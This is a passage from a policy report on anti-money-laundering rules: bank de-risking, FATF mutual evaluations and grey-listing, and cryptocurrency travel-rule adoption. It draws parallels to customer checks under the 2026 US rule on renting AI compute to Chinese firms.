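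The following example is invented. A New York bank earns $8 on each payment it handles for a foreign bank, after processing costs. Reviewing a foreign bank costs $60,000 a year however many payments it sends, because an analyst has to study its owners, controls and home country. The New York bank also estimates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a given foreign bank will draw it into a scandal with a $500 million fine, which adds an expected cost of $50,000 a year for each foreign bank.

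| Foreign bank | Payments a year | Income | Profit after review | Profit after review and expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5,000 | $40,000 | −$20,000 | −$70,000 |
| Medium | 10,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
| Large | 200,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,540,000 | $1,490,000 |

The cost of the review alone makes the small bank an unprofitable customer for the New York bank, and the possible fine makes the medium bank unprofitable too. The large bank remains very profitable, although it sends 40 times as many payments as the small one and may well carry more criminal money. The New York bank could keep the small bank as a customer by charging it $22 a payment, but the small bank's own customers might not pay that.

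The example assumes that the chance of a fine is the same for every customer. If that chance rose in line with the number of payments, the risk would weigh less on small banks. But one bad customer is enough for a scandal, and the manager who approves an account gets little credit for a $20,000 profit and a lot of blame for a fine. So a small chance of a huge fine probably affects the manager's decision more than its expected cost would suggest.

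All but the largest of the banks in GAO's sample told the agency that they limited products, customers or locations to hold down compliance costs. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses, and one small bank decided against opening a branch near a college because of the cost of monitoring the college's many international students. One credit union instead accepted money services businesses and charged them a monthly fee to help cover the extra work.

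### The loss of correspondent accounts

De-risking means ending or refusing business with a whole class of customers or a whole country instead of managing each customer's risk. The best data on it concern correspondent accounts, because records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, show which banks still deal with each other.

*Fixing AML* (Woodsome and Ramachandran, 2018) cites a Financial Stability Board analysis of SWIFT data which found that active correspondent relationships fell by 6 percent from 2011 to the end of 2016. Those in dollars and in euros each fell by 15 percent. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020), published by the Bank for International Settlements, also used SWIFT data and found that active correspondent banks fell in number by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018. The two studies may not count the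 same thing, so they don't prove that the decline sped up.

The value of cross-border payments grew over the same period. Many banks had more correspondents than they needed, and sent their payments through those that remained. A country with only a few correspondents has fewer alternatives when one withdraws. In 2016 the International Monetary Fund reported that only two of Belize's nine banks had kept correspondents offering full services. According to later SWIFT data, the Pacific islands lost about 60 percent of their correspondents between 2011 and 2022.

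### Somali remittances and charities

In 2013, a few months after HSBC's settlement, Barclays told most of its money transfer customers in Britain that it would close their accounts. One of them was Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia. Somalis abroad sent home more than $1 billion a year, and few banks in Somalia could receive foreign payments. Barclays had tightened its criteria for the whole sector and did not accuse Dahabshiil of laundering money.

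Dahabshiil sued, arguing that Barclays was abusing a dominant position in banking services for money transfer companies. In November 2013 the High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until a trial. The judge found that Dahabshiil had an arguable case and could suffer serious harm before then, but did not decide whether closing the account would be unlawful. The companies settled in April 2014, and Dahabshiil got until September to make other arrangements. It survived, so the closure did not cut Somalia off, but a smaller company might not have been able to afford the lawsuit.

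Woodsome and Ramachandran report that in a 2015 World Bank survey, 28 percent of money transfer companies said they had lost access to ordinary banking services. A quarter of those had found no alternative.

The Charity & Security Network, which campaigns for charities' access to banking, commissioned a telephone survey of 305 American nonprofits that work abroad. Its 2017 report found that two-thirds had trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than closed accounts, which about 6 percent reported. About 42 percent said they had carried cash when they couldn't send money in time. Cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer, so in those cases the banks' checks left investigators with less information.

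### How far money-laundering rules are to blame

Countries lost correspondent banks for several reasons. Woodsome and Ramachandran note that the steepest declines came in small countries and in those with a reputation for money laundering, terrorism or sanctions evasion. Small countries may send too few payments to cover a bank's costs. In Iran and North Korea, sanctions would have driven banks away even without money-laundering rules. Rice and her colleagues found that correspondent banks retreated more from countries with poor governance and weak controls, which suggests that low volume was not the only cause.

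*Broken Relationships*, by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, isolates the effect of enforcement more directly. It uses confidential data on correspondent banking relationships that ended because of stricter enforcement of financial-crime rules to compare exporters in emerging Europe whose banks did and did not lose these relationships. The affected firms exported less, and some stopped exporting. Domestic sales made up for only part of the lost exports, and the firms' revenue and employment shrank.

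Comparing firms in the same country gives stronger evidence than counting closed accounts, because the firms faced much the same economy. But the banks that lost their correspondents may have been weaker in other ways. The results for emerging Europe also may not apply to a Pacific island where every bank depends on the same few correspondents.

The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy*, which Congress had ordered, concluded in April 2023 that profit was the main factor in banks' decisions to close accounts. Anti-money-laundering rules still influence those decisions, because the cost of complying with them affects how profitable an account is. The Treasury found that small money transfer companies, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with few transactions suffered most. It recommended more consistent examinations and longer notice before banks close such accounts, but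 it did not propose requiring banks to keep any customer.

### The American dispute over "debanking"

The debate in the United States has since moved from foreign banks to domestic politics. Conservatives, gun sellers and cryptocurrency companies complained that banks had closed their accounts because of their views or their industry, which many of them called "debanking". In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticizing banks, and to look for banks that had refused customers because of politics, religion or lawful business activity.

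In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries, including oil, firearms and tobacco, or required extra approval to serve them, between 2020 and 2023. The findings cover written policies toward industries and do not show how often a bank closed an account because of a customer's politics.

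Banks' trade associations replied that banks want as many customers as they can profitably serve, and that vague rules and heavy-handed examiners make them close accounts. When Trump sued JPMorgan in January 2026, the bank said it does not close accounts for political or religious reasons but does close accounts that create legal or regulatory risk.

Both explanations can be true of different closures. Money-laundering rules probably explain why a bank drops a check-cashing shop after an examiner's criticism, but they aren't needed to explain why a bank avoids oil companies for the sake of its image. Outsiders can seldom tell why a bank closed an account, because it is not allowed to reveal a suspicious activity report even to defend itself. Removing reputation risk from examinations will help customers whom banks considered embarrassing, but it will do little for a Somali transfer company,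 which a bank can still refuse because its account loses money.

### Customers that computing providers might refuse

A data center without a license that turns away a large Chinese customer is obeying the 2026 remote-access rule. De-risking would start when providers refuse customers the rule allows them to serve.

Small Chinese customers are an example. A Shenzhen company that rents 100 H100s uses about 13 percent of the 12 million aggregate TPP allowed without a license. The rule is unclear on whether a data center must add together the computing power used by all its restricted customers. If it must, eight such companies, with 800 H100s between them, would exceed the limit. The simplest way to stay under the limit would be to accept none of them.

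Companies from unrestricted countries may also have trouble getting service if they have a Chinese shareholder, because the data center operator has to find out about the shareholder even when no license is needed. A cautious operator could decide that a small start-up isn't worth the effort. It could also mistake a Chinese name or birthplace for Chinese ownership, much as the small American bank treated international students as a risk.

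For chip sellers, the risk comes from the license requirement for five listed countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), which exempts American companies' data centers but not local ones. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Ramkishen Rajan of the National University of Singapore points out that two companies in the same building could face quite different rules.

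Paperwork alone is unlikely to make a large local buyer unprofitable to supply, because several hundred advanced chips cost tens of millions of dollars. Delay matters more. BIS will decide applications to supply data centers with Chinese customers case by case, and The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not said which factors it will weigh. It is also unclear what happens to a data center that applies to keep existing Chinese customers but has no license when the 90 days run out. A seller with more orders than chips could avoid the uncertainty by supplying American companies first.

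That advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions the president's recent comments about restricting data centers that American companies run abroad, though no policy has followed.

### The first weeks of the 2026 rule

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low for a modern data center. An analyst at the rating agency S&P estimates that it corresponds to about one megawatt of power, according to Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*. He thinks most data centers are large enough to fall under the rule. He also expects that some in Southeast Asia will have to look for new customers because they lease so much to Chinese companies.

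Data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have raised about $49 billion in loans since 2023, often against contracts with Chinese tenants. Lenders have reacted quickly to the rule. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* reports that several bankers told Bloomberg they had put deals tied to Chinese customers on hold or decided not to take part. Even before the rule, some lenders had asked for larger upfront payments and termination fees. A proposed $300 million loan for chips in Thailand that Tencent would use would fall due immediately if Tencent were added to a certain US blacklist.

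The doubts have spread to Japan, where one lender is taking legal advice on a $255 million loan for chips that the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu will use. The lender has good reason to ask, because the rule's restriction on large Chinese customers applies to data centers in any country. The Business Times describes Japan as outside the rule, but Japan is only outside the rule's five-country list.

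These decisions resemble de-risking because the lenders are reacting to the tenants' nationality. They are also ordinary credit judgments, since a borrower that may lose its main tenant is less likely to repay. Refusing to lend to data centers whose Chinese tenants were well below the threshold would be clearer evidence of de-risking, but the reports describe no such case.

DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which rents 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. The United States had blacklisted Speedmatrix and its parent, Megaspeed, on November 24 over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bridge Data Centres, also based in Singapore, had removed Megaspeed as a customer in February, after US officials began to investigate it. Megaspeed denies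 the allegations. Both operators acted on suspicions about one company, as they should in a risk-based system, although Bridge did not wait for an official finding.

Malaysia's government has told data center operators to comply with the US AI chip rule. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the rule would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He is still asking Washington how it applies to services for third parties. His ministry has advised data centers not to host or serve Megaspeed or six related companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

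Singapore's ministries are discussing the rule with US officials. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wants legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

Some operators expect little disruption. The Singaporean telecommunications company Singtel told The Business Times that its chip rental service mostly serves public-sector and research customers in Singapore. The American operator Digital Realty expects an advantage over local rivals, but says it will choose the customers for its next Singapore building more carefully.

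Malaysia has more to lose, because data centers and cloud projects made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor, the center of the boom, told The Straits Times that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective" (*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in a worst case, in which data centers are disrupted for six months and companies postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The national loss would be small, but it would fall heavily on Johor and on operators with Chinese tenants.

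None of this shows how many lawful customers providers have refused. Malaysia's trade ministry does not yet know which operators have Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators never had to disclose this, and those that only supply the building and power may not know who uses the chips. Malaysia plans to make data centers report how many controlled chips they have, and is also collecting customer information. Without figures from before November 2026, it will be hard to separate the rule's effect from that of the wider fall in AI investment, which had already made lenders nervous.

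### Ways to keep lawful customers

Shared verification lowers the fixed cost of checking a customer. Woodsome and Ramachandran describe "KYC utilities", central databases to which a small bank uploads its documents once, free of charge, and which its correspondents pay to consult. In the invented example, a utility that halved the cost of a review to $30,000 would turn the New York bank's loss on the small foreign bank into a $10,000 profit before the possible fine, but a $40,000 loss after it. A utility therefore works best if the government also says how far a bank may rely on it and who is liable for a mistake. Woodsome and Ramachandran found banks asking regulators for this guidance.

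Computing providers could share ownership papers in the same way. A start-up with a Chinese shareholder would prove once that it is under the threshold and outside the headquarters test, and could show the result to any data center. The accuracy of the papers would still depend on the start-up's honesty, and a false file would mislead every provider that relied on it.

A safe harbor reduces the fear of fines. Since January 2021, American law has protected banks that keep an account open at investigators' written request. BIS could give data centers similar protection, and extend it to cover service to any customer below the threshold that passed a defined set of checks. The protection should not cover a provider that ignored evidence that a customer was lying. BIS could also approve individual companies in advance. The Legal 500 explains that approved companies in the United Arab Emirates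 can receive chips without a license, though the restriction on large Chinese customers still applies to them. A similar list for Malaysia or Brazil would let a local operator qualify for chips despite its country's reputation, but big companies would find it easiest to get on the list.

Checks can also grow with the size of the customer. Suppose that a provider rents H100s at $2 an hour and keeps 10 percent as profit. A customer that rents eight of them all year brings in:

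8 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.10 ≈ $14,000

A $20,000 ownership review could make a small customer unprofitable, but it would hardly matter for a customer with 758 chips, who would bring in about $1.3 million. A provider could therefore verify the identity and headquarters of small customers, and ask for ownership papers only from larger ones.

The 2025 US framework, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, scaled its duties in this way. It would have let a buyer outside restricted countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. BIS could restore a smaller allowance for local companies in the five countries. Smugglers could split orders between several buyers to stay under the limit, so sellers would have to check for shared owners and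 addresses.

Customers whom a provider still refuses need time to move. Since April 2026, British banks have generally had to give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing a newly opened account, with exceptions for suspected crime. A similar rule would be useful for computing, because a developer that loses its cluster halfway through training could lose months of work. BIS could also ask data centers to report how many customers they refuse and why, which would show whether providers are dropping customers the rule allows them to serve.

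## International evaluation and grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force

A New York bank that handles a payment for a Fijian hotel relies on Fiji to make Fijian banks check their customers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has persuaded most countries to adopt such rules without a treaty, a court or any power to fine a government. It publishes ratings of how well each country meets its standards, and governments fear how banks and investors will react to a bad rating.

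FATF (2026) lists 38 member countries and territories, including Russia, whose membership it suspended in 2023. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to countries outside FATF, so the system covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

### How a mutual evaluation works

In a mutual evaluation, officials from several countries, usually bank supervisors, prosecutors or financial intelligence analysts, review another country's system. They study the country's laws and statistics, then visit to see how the system works in practice. For Canada's latest evaluation, a team from six FATF members and a regional body spent three weeks there in November 2025. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026) says the team held more than 80 sessions, interviewed about 700 people and wrote a 400-page report.

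The assessors give two sets of ratings, as Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains. For technical compliance, they compare the country's laws and powers with each of the 40 recommendations, and rate each from compliant to non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as stopping criminals from hiding behind companies, and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low. A country that requires banks to identify beneficial owners could rate well on technical compliance but poorly on effectiveness if its banks accept whatever name the customer gives.

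FATF's members debate the draft report at plenary meetings, held every February, June and October. They normally decide by consensus, so a government that dislikes a rating has to persuade the other members to change it. FATF then checks the report for quality and consistency before publishing it.

Canada received six substantial and five moderate ratings for effectiveness, and was partially compliant with four recommendations. These results put it in regular follow-up, with three years to complete twelve priority actions. Countries with weaker results go into enhanced follow-up and are monitored more closely.

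### The grey list and the black list

A country with very poor results can end up on one of FATF's two public lists. In the previous round of evaluations, FATF considered a country for listing if, for example, it was rated low on six of the 11 outcomes or below "largely compliant" on 20 of the 40 recommendations. The country usually had a year to improve. If it made too little progress, it agreed on an action plan with FATF and went on the grey list.

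A country leaves the grey list after it completes its plan and a visiting team confirms the reforms. FATF added Monaco in June 2024 (NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026) and removed it 28 months later, on October 30, 2026. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that Monaco had increased its seizures of suspected criminal property (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

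The October plenary, the last of 2026, also removed the other three countries in that headline and added none. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had listed 22 jurisdictions in June, so 18 remain on the grey list.

| | Grey list | Black list |
|---|---|---|
| Official name | Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring | High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action |
| Meaning | The country has serious weaknesses but has promised to fix them by agreed dates | The weaknesses are grave enough for FATF to ask other countries to protect themselves |
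| What FATF asks of others | Consider the listing when judging risk | Apply enhanced checks and, for Iran and North Korea, countermeasures |
| Members | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea |

FATF has warned Vietnam that it will consider further steps unless the country makes tangible progress by February 2027. Myanmar could face countermeasures on the same timetable, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List*.

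Banks' legal duties toward listed countries come from national law. In the United States, grey-listing does not by itself require a bank to apply enhanced checks to every customer connected to the country. Since June 30, 2026, Britain has required country-based enhanced checks only for black-listed countries, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). The European Union keeps its own list, and Monaco was still on it after FATF removed it from the grey list, according to Мінфін's *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026). Much of the pressure from the grey list therefore comes from banks and investors who decide for themselves that a country is too risky or too much work.

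### Does listing change laws?

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse tracked when listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF requires. Listed countries acted sooner, and the effect was stronger in those more exposed to international markets. That difference supports the idea that governments act because they fear losing business, since embarrassment alone should work about as well on isolated countries.

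However, FATF doesn't list countries at random, and a listed country's action plan often includes passing this kind of law. Morse's results are good evidence that listing speeds up lawmaking, but much weaker evidence about whether prosecutors use the laws.

South Africa's experience suggests that the threat of listing can be enough to make a country change its laws, but that new laws alone may not satisfy FATF. In December 2022, South Africa's parliament amended five laws at once in the hope of staying off the grey list. FATF listed the country two months later anyway, and it stayed on the list until October 2025 while it worked on investigations, prosecutions and supervision.

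### What listing costs a country

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund used data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 emerging and developing economies. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). They separately estimated declines of 3.0 percent of GDP for direct investment, 2.9 percent for portfolio investment such as shares and bonds, and 3.6 percent for other flows such as bank loans.

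Listed countries differ from unlisted ones in many ways that also affect investment, so Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine-learning method that picks the most useful control variables from a long list of country characteristics. This reduces the risk of leaving out an important variable, but it cannot adjust for anything missing from their data, such as a political crisis that both scares investors and weakens law enforcement.

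Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016). They used SWIFT records of payments between pairs of countries and found that the number of payments a country received fell by up to 10 percent after it was listed, while the number it sent did not change. They found little evidence of an effect on trade.

Payments fell more from countries whose own money-laundering controls were weak. This would be surprising if cautious banks in well-regulated countries were the main cause of the decline. One possible explanation is that some of the lost payments were criminal, in which case part of the decline was what FATF wanted.

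The two estimates differ in size and in what they measure. If a country normally receives foreign capital worth 15 percent of its GDP, a loss of 7.6 percent of GDP would be about half of that capital, while a 10 percent fall would equal 1.5 percent of GDP. Collin and his colleagues counted the number of payments, so a canceled $500 million factory investment would count the same as a canceled $500 transfer to a relative. Both results could be right if listing deters a few large investors but leaves most ordinary payments unaffected.

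The IMF figure is also an average for a varied group of countries. Billions of dollars can pass through a small financial center on their way elsewhere, so a drop in these flows can be huge relative to GDP without many local people losing their jobs. The payments study makes a closer comparison because it follows the same pairs of countries over time. It is more reliable on how listing affects everyday banking, but it could miss most of the damage to investment.

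### Criticisms of FATF and its replies

Governments can pass laws much faster than they can train detectives to enforce them. FATF's 2022 review found that countries had satisfactorily adopted 76 percent of its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that effectiveness lagged far behind. Thomson said in October 2026 that assessors had rated 84 percent of outcomes in the least developed countries as low.

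FATF has responded by giving more weight to results. It added the effectiveness ratings in 2013, and the methodology it adopted in 2022 for the current round puts more emphasis on them and on each country's risks. The three-year deadlines for priority actions are also new. Assessors still infer effectiveness from statistics, sample cases and interviews, most of which the country supplies. They could test it more directly by posing as customers, as Findley and his colleagues did with company sellers.

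Poor countries have little say in the standards. South Africa is the only African country among FATF's members, and none of the 18 places on the grey list is a member in its own right. FATF does list members, as it did with Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but they can argue their case at the meeting where FATF decides. Non-members depend on their regional bodies.

FATF has made some concessions. It invites guest countries to its meetings, and FATF (2025) lists Nigeria, Jamaica and Kenya among them, even though Kenya is on the grey list. In 2024 it said it would generally not put the least developed countries through the listing process unless they posed a significant risk, and it raised the financial-sector size at which other countries enter that process. The October 2026 plenary agreed on tailored assessments for countries with few resources, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries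 agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. These changes reduce the harm to poor countries, but the countries invited as guests are still not members.

Some governments have used FATF's demands as a pretext for controlling their critics. After a critical evaluation in 2019, Türkiye passed a law in December 2020 that expanded inspections of associations and let the interior minister suspend officials on trial for terrorism offenses. Human rights groups objected because Turkish prosecutors often brought such charges against peaceful activists. The law went far beyond FATF's recommendation on nonprofits, which concerns those that terrorists are likely to abuse. FATF still put Türkiye on the grey list after the law passed.

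FATF began a study of such unintended consequences in 2021. In 2023 it revised the recommendation to stress that measures must be focused, proportionate to the risk, and not unduly disruptive to legitimate charities. Assessors can now lower a country's rating for overreach. This gives charities a useful argument, but a government that wants to silence them may accept a poor rating on one of the forty recommendations.

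### The 2026 evaluation of the United States

Large financial centers may have less to fear from FATF. It published its evaluation of the United States on December 1, 2026, after a site visit in March. *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that the country received high or substantial ratings on nine of the 11 outcomes and fully or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations. *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the evaluation as calling the American system "mature and highly capable" despite "longstanding gaps".

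The widest gap in the United States is in company ownership. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF rated the country low on ownership transparency, as it had in 2016. ABC Color adds that FATF criticized the exemption of American companies from the ownership register and the lack of comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties for lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and firms that set up companies. FATF put the country in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to address the main problems.

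The British Virgin Islands, a popular place to set up shell companies, is on the grey list, but the United States is not, even though its companies can also hide their owners. FATF defends this by saying that it judges the whole system, and much of the American system is strong. US authorities obtained 6,441 convictions of individuals for money laundering and recovered more than $18 billion between 2021 and 2025. Two weak outcomes would have been far too few to trigger a review for listing under the previous round's criteria.

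Adding up ratings is a consistent rule, but it lets a country make up for a serious weakness with good policing elsewhere, and a launderer needs only one weakness. The evaluation also highlights TD Bank's penalties as an example of enforcement, although most of the bank's transactions had gone unmonitored for six years before the penalties.

FATF also had little leverage over the most important decision, which was to make the ownership exemption permanent. FinCEN did so five months after the assessors' visit, when it could easily have foreseen their criticism. Even a grey-listing might have had little effect, because banks around the world need dollars and could hardly stop dealing with the United States.

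### What a counterpart for computing would need

An international body that evaluated countries' oversight of compute providers would need a standard that all its members wanted to enforce. China belongs to FATF because it, too, wants to catch money launderers, but it would not help enforce a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. Governments could more easily agree on a neutral duty, such as identifying anyone who rents a cluster above a certain size, keeping records of the rental, and answering other governments' questions about it.

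The body would also need assessors. FATF borrows them from national agencies, but few governments have staff who supervise how data centers check their customers. The first teams would have to combine export-control officers, bank supervisors and engineers. Many of the engineers would probably come from the companies under review, so the body would need rules on conflicts of interest.

A bad rating would matter only if it hurt the country. Lenders paused some data center deals within weeks of the 2026 remote-access rule, which suggests they would notice a listing. Chip sellers might respond too, but they care most about whether BIS will grant a license. The list would therefore have little effect unless BIS used it in licensing decisions. Even then, a country that already had enough chips, or could buy them from China, would have less reason to worry.

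BIS has threatened its own penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule, and Legal 500 notes that these could include a lower export-control status. BIS can act much faster than FATF because it doesn't need other governments to agree. But other governments have no part in setting the standard or judging whether a country has failed it. They may see BIS's decisions as trade policy, especially since the five-country license requirement exempts American companies.

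BIS could borrow FATF's procedure without waiting for an international body. It could publish the criteria for its five-country list, give each country an action plan, and remove a country once inspectors confirmed that it had carried out the plan. Malaysia would then know what it had to do, and its ministers could justify the burden at home. BIS already has a starting point for the criteria, because it plans to consider the strength of a country's export controls and the country's cooperation on enforcement when reviewing license applications.

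*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization partly modelled on FATF. It would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met an agreed standard. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. These penalties would be much firmer than FATF's because governments would impose them by law, whereas FATF leaves the response mainly to banks and investors.

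Firm penalties would give small countries a strong reason to comply, but they would make it harder to refuse certification to a large one. If the organization refused to certify the United States or China, members would have to stop importing many of that country's goods, so they would probably look for a reason to certify it instead. FATF has avoided that choice by using enhanced follow-up for the United States. A computing body would need a similar intermediate step more urgently, because developers train most of the largest models in the United States and China.

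## Extending the duties to cryptocurrency exchanges

In October 2018 FATF extended its standards to firms that trade, hold or transfer cryptocurrency. These firms are the nearest precedent for compute providers, because they too had to fit duties written for banks to a technology that works quite differently. The inventors of cryptocurrency wanted to let people pay each other without a bank.

### Why governments chose exchanges

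Cryptocurrency payments appear on a blockchain, a shared public record of how much one address sent to another. An address is a string of characters, and whoever holds its secret key can spend the funds at that address. The key is stored in a wallet, which is a piece of software or a device. Anyone can set up a wallet without giving a name, so a government that wants to know who paid whom may have no company to ask.

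Most people who hold cryptocurrency eventually want ordinary money, because they can rarely use cryptocurrency for expenses such as rent. An exchange converts one into the other. It usually holds its customers' keys, so it can connect names with wallet addresses. Suppose a thief moves stolen coins through twenty wallets and then sells them on an exchange. Investigators can follow the coins through the public record, but they need the exchange to identify the seller.

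American regulators were able to apply existing law to exchanges because the Bank Secrecy Act covers money transmitters, including businesses that transmit "value that substitutes for currency". FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025) cites 2019 guidance explaining that this phrase covers cryptocurrency, whatever technology the business uses. BIS had no similar phrase to rely on when it wrote its rule on rented computing.

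In June 2019, FATF adopted detailed requirements for cryptocurrency firms (FATF, 2026). Countries should license or register these firms, supervise them, and make them check their customers. The firms must also follow the travel rule, which has been the hardest duty to adapt to cryptocurrency.

### Sending names alongside coins

Banks can follow the travel rule fairly easily, because their payment messages already have fields for the sender's and recipient's names and account numbers. A blockchain transfer has fields for addresses and amounts but none for the customers' identities. Adding names would also be a bad idea, since anyone could read them.

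Suppose Ana has an account at an exchange called Maple and wants to send $5,000 in bitcoin to Ben, who uses an exchange called Palm. DNSRF's *Lessons from KYC in Cryptocurrencies*, a blog post written for the domain-name industry, gives FATF's threshold as $1,000, so the rule applies. Maple has to do three things that the blockchain does not do for it:

1. It must find out whether a firm controls Ben's address, and which one.
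2. It must satisfy itself that Palm is a genuine exchange, because it is about to hand over Ana's personal details.
3. It must send the information immediately and securely through a separate system that Palm can read, and Palm must match it to the coins.

Exchanges could not do this efficiently with private arrangements. If every pair of exchanges needed its own connection, 100 exchanges would need:

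(100 × 99) ÷ 2 = 4,950 connections

With a common standard, each exchange connects once. DNSRF credits the travel rule with pushing platforms to develop compatible systems together.

A common format does not help if Palm's country has not adopted the rule. Palm may then have no system for receiving Ana's details and no duty to send Ben's when he pays her back. Maple can refuse the transfer and perhaps lose a customer, or make it without a proper exchange of information. This is called the sunrise problem because the rule, like the sunrise, arrives at different times in different countries.

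### Seven years of adoption

FATF's annual surveys show steady growth in the number of countries with a travel-rule law:

| Survey | Countries that answered | Had passed a law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 | 35 | 39% |
| 2024 | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 2025 | 117 | 85 | 73% |
| 2026 | 109 | 91 | 83% |

The 83 percent at the head of FATF's (2026) press statement makes adoption look more complete than it is. Only six more countries had a law than a year earlier, but the share rose by ten percentage points because fewer countries answered the question. FATF did not ask countries that were still deciding how to treat cryptocurrency, and it assumes that the 58 that did not respond to the survey made no progress. The 91 countries with a law are about 44 percent of the 205 in FATF's network.

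On those numbers, the rule would apply at both ends of a transfer for only about one in five pairs of countries. But counting countries overstates the gap, because trading is concentrated. FATF says the countries it tracks most closely account for about 97 percent of the world market.

Enforcement is weaker. Of the 91 countries with a travel rule law, 55 have never issued a finding or taken any other supervisory action on it. FATF attributes this partly to many of the laws being new. The survey answers are also unverified, and outside assessors are harsher. In published evaluations, only 43 of 149 countries met or mostly met FATF's requirement on preventive measures, which includes the travel rule.

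Some governments have banned cryptocurrency firms to avoid the work of supervising them, but they still have to find the firms that ignore the ban. In 2026, 33 countries reported a full or partial ban, and assessors rated only six of them largely compliant with the standard.

Offshore exchanges take advantage of the uneven rules. Some advise customers to hide their location with a virtual private network, or charge less because they spend less on checks. Others open accounts at licensed exchanges by posing as individual customers, then use them to trade for thousands of customers of their own. Large banks have the same problem with nested banks. About a third of countries with licensing rules now require some foreign exchanges to get a license if they serve local customers.

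### Wallets that no firm controls

If Ben keeps his coins in his own wallet instead of at Palm, no firm receives Maple's message. Maple still knows Ana, and it can ask her who Ben is and examine the history of his address. But once Ben has the coins, he can send them to another private wallet without any firm checking either person or reporting the payment.

FATF wants exchanges to examine transfers involving riskier wallets more closely and to use software that traces coins across the blockchain. If Maple traces coins to a known theft, it has a reason to question them, even if they passed through several wallets on the way. Maple can't identify the owners of those wallets from the trace alone.

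Of the 66 countries that gave FATF a risk rating for direct payments between people using private wallets, 58 rated the risk high. Yet only 31 of 133 said they collected and assessed data on the size of this activity. FATF has tried to measure it but could not give a definitive figure because different companies' data differed so much.

The rules are also hard to apply to decentralized finance, in which software carries out trades or loans without an exchange holding the customers' money. FATF applies its standards where a person or company really controls the software, but identifying who does is difficult. Forty-four countries told FATF that their measures cover these arrangements, and two had licensed or registered one.

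### Stablecoin issuers and their direct customers

Stablecoins offer regulators another point of control. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. Many issuers can freeze a coin wherever it is, even if they don't know who holds it. That power matters because, according to FATF, most of the criminal activity identified on blockchains now involves stablecoins.

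In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal framework for stablecoin issuers. On April 8, 2026, FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office jointly proposed the accompanying anti-money-laundering and sanctions rules (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) compares the programs issuers would need with those of traditional financial institutions.

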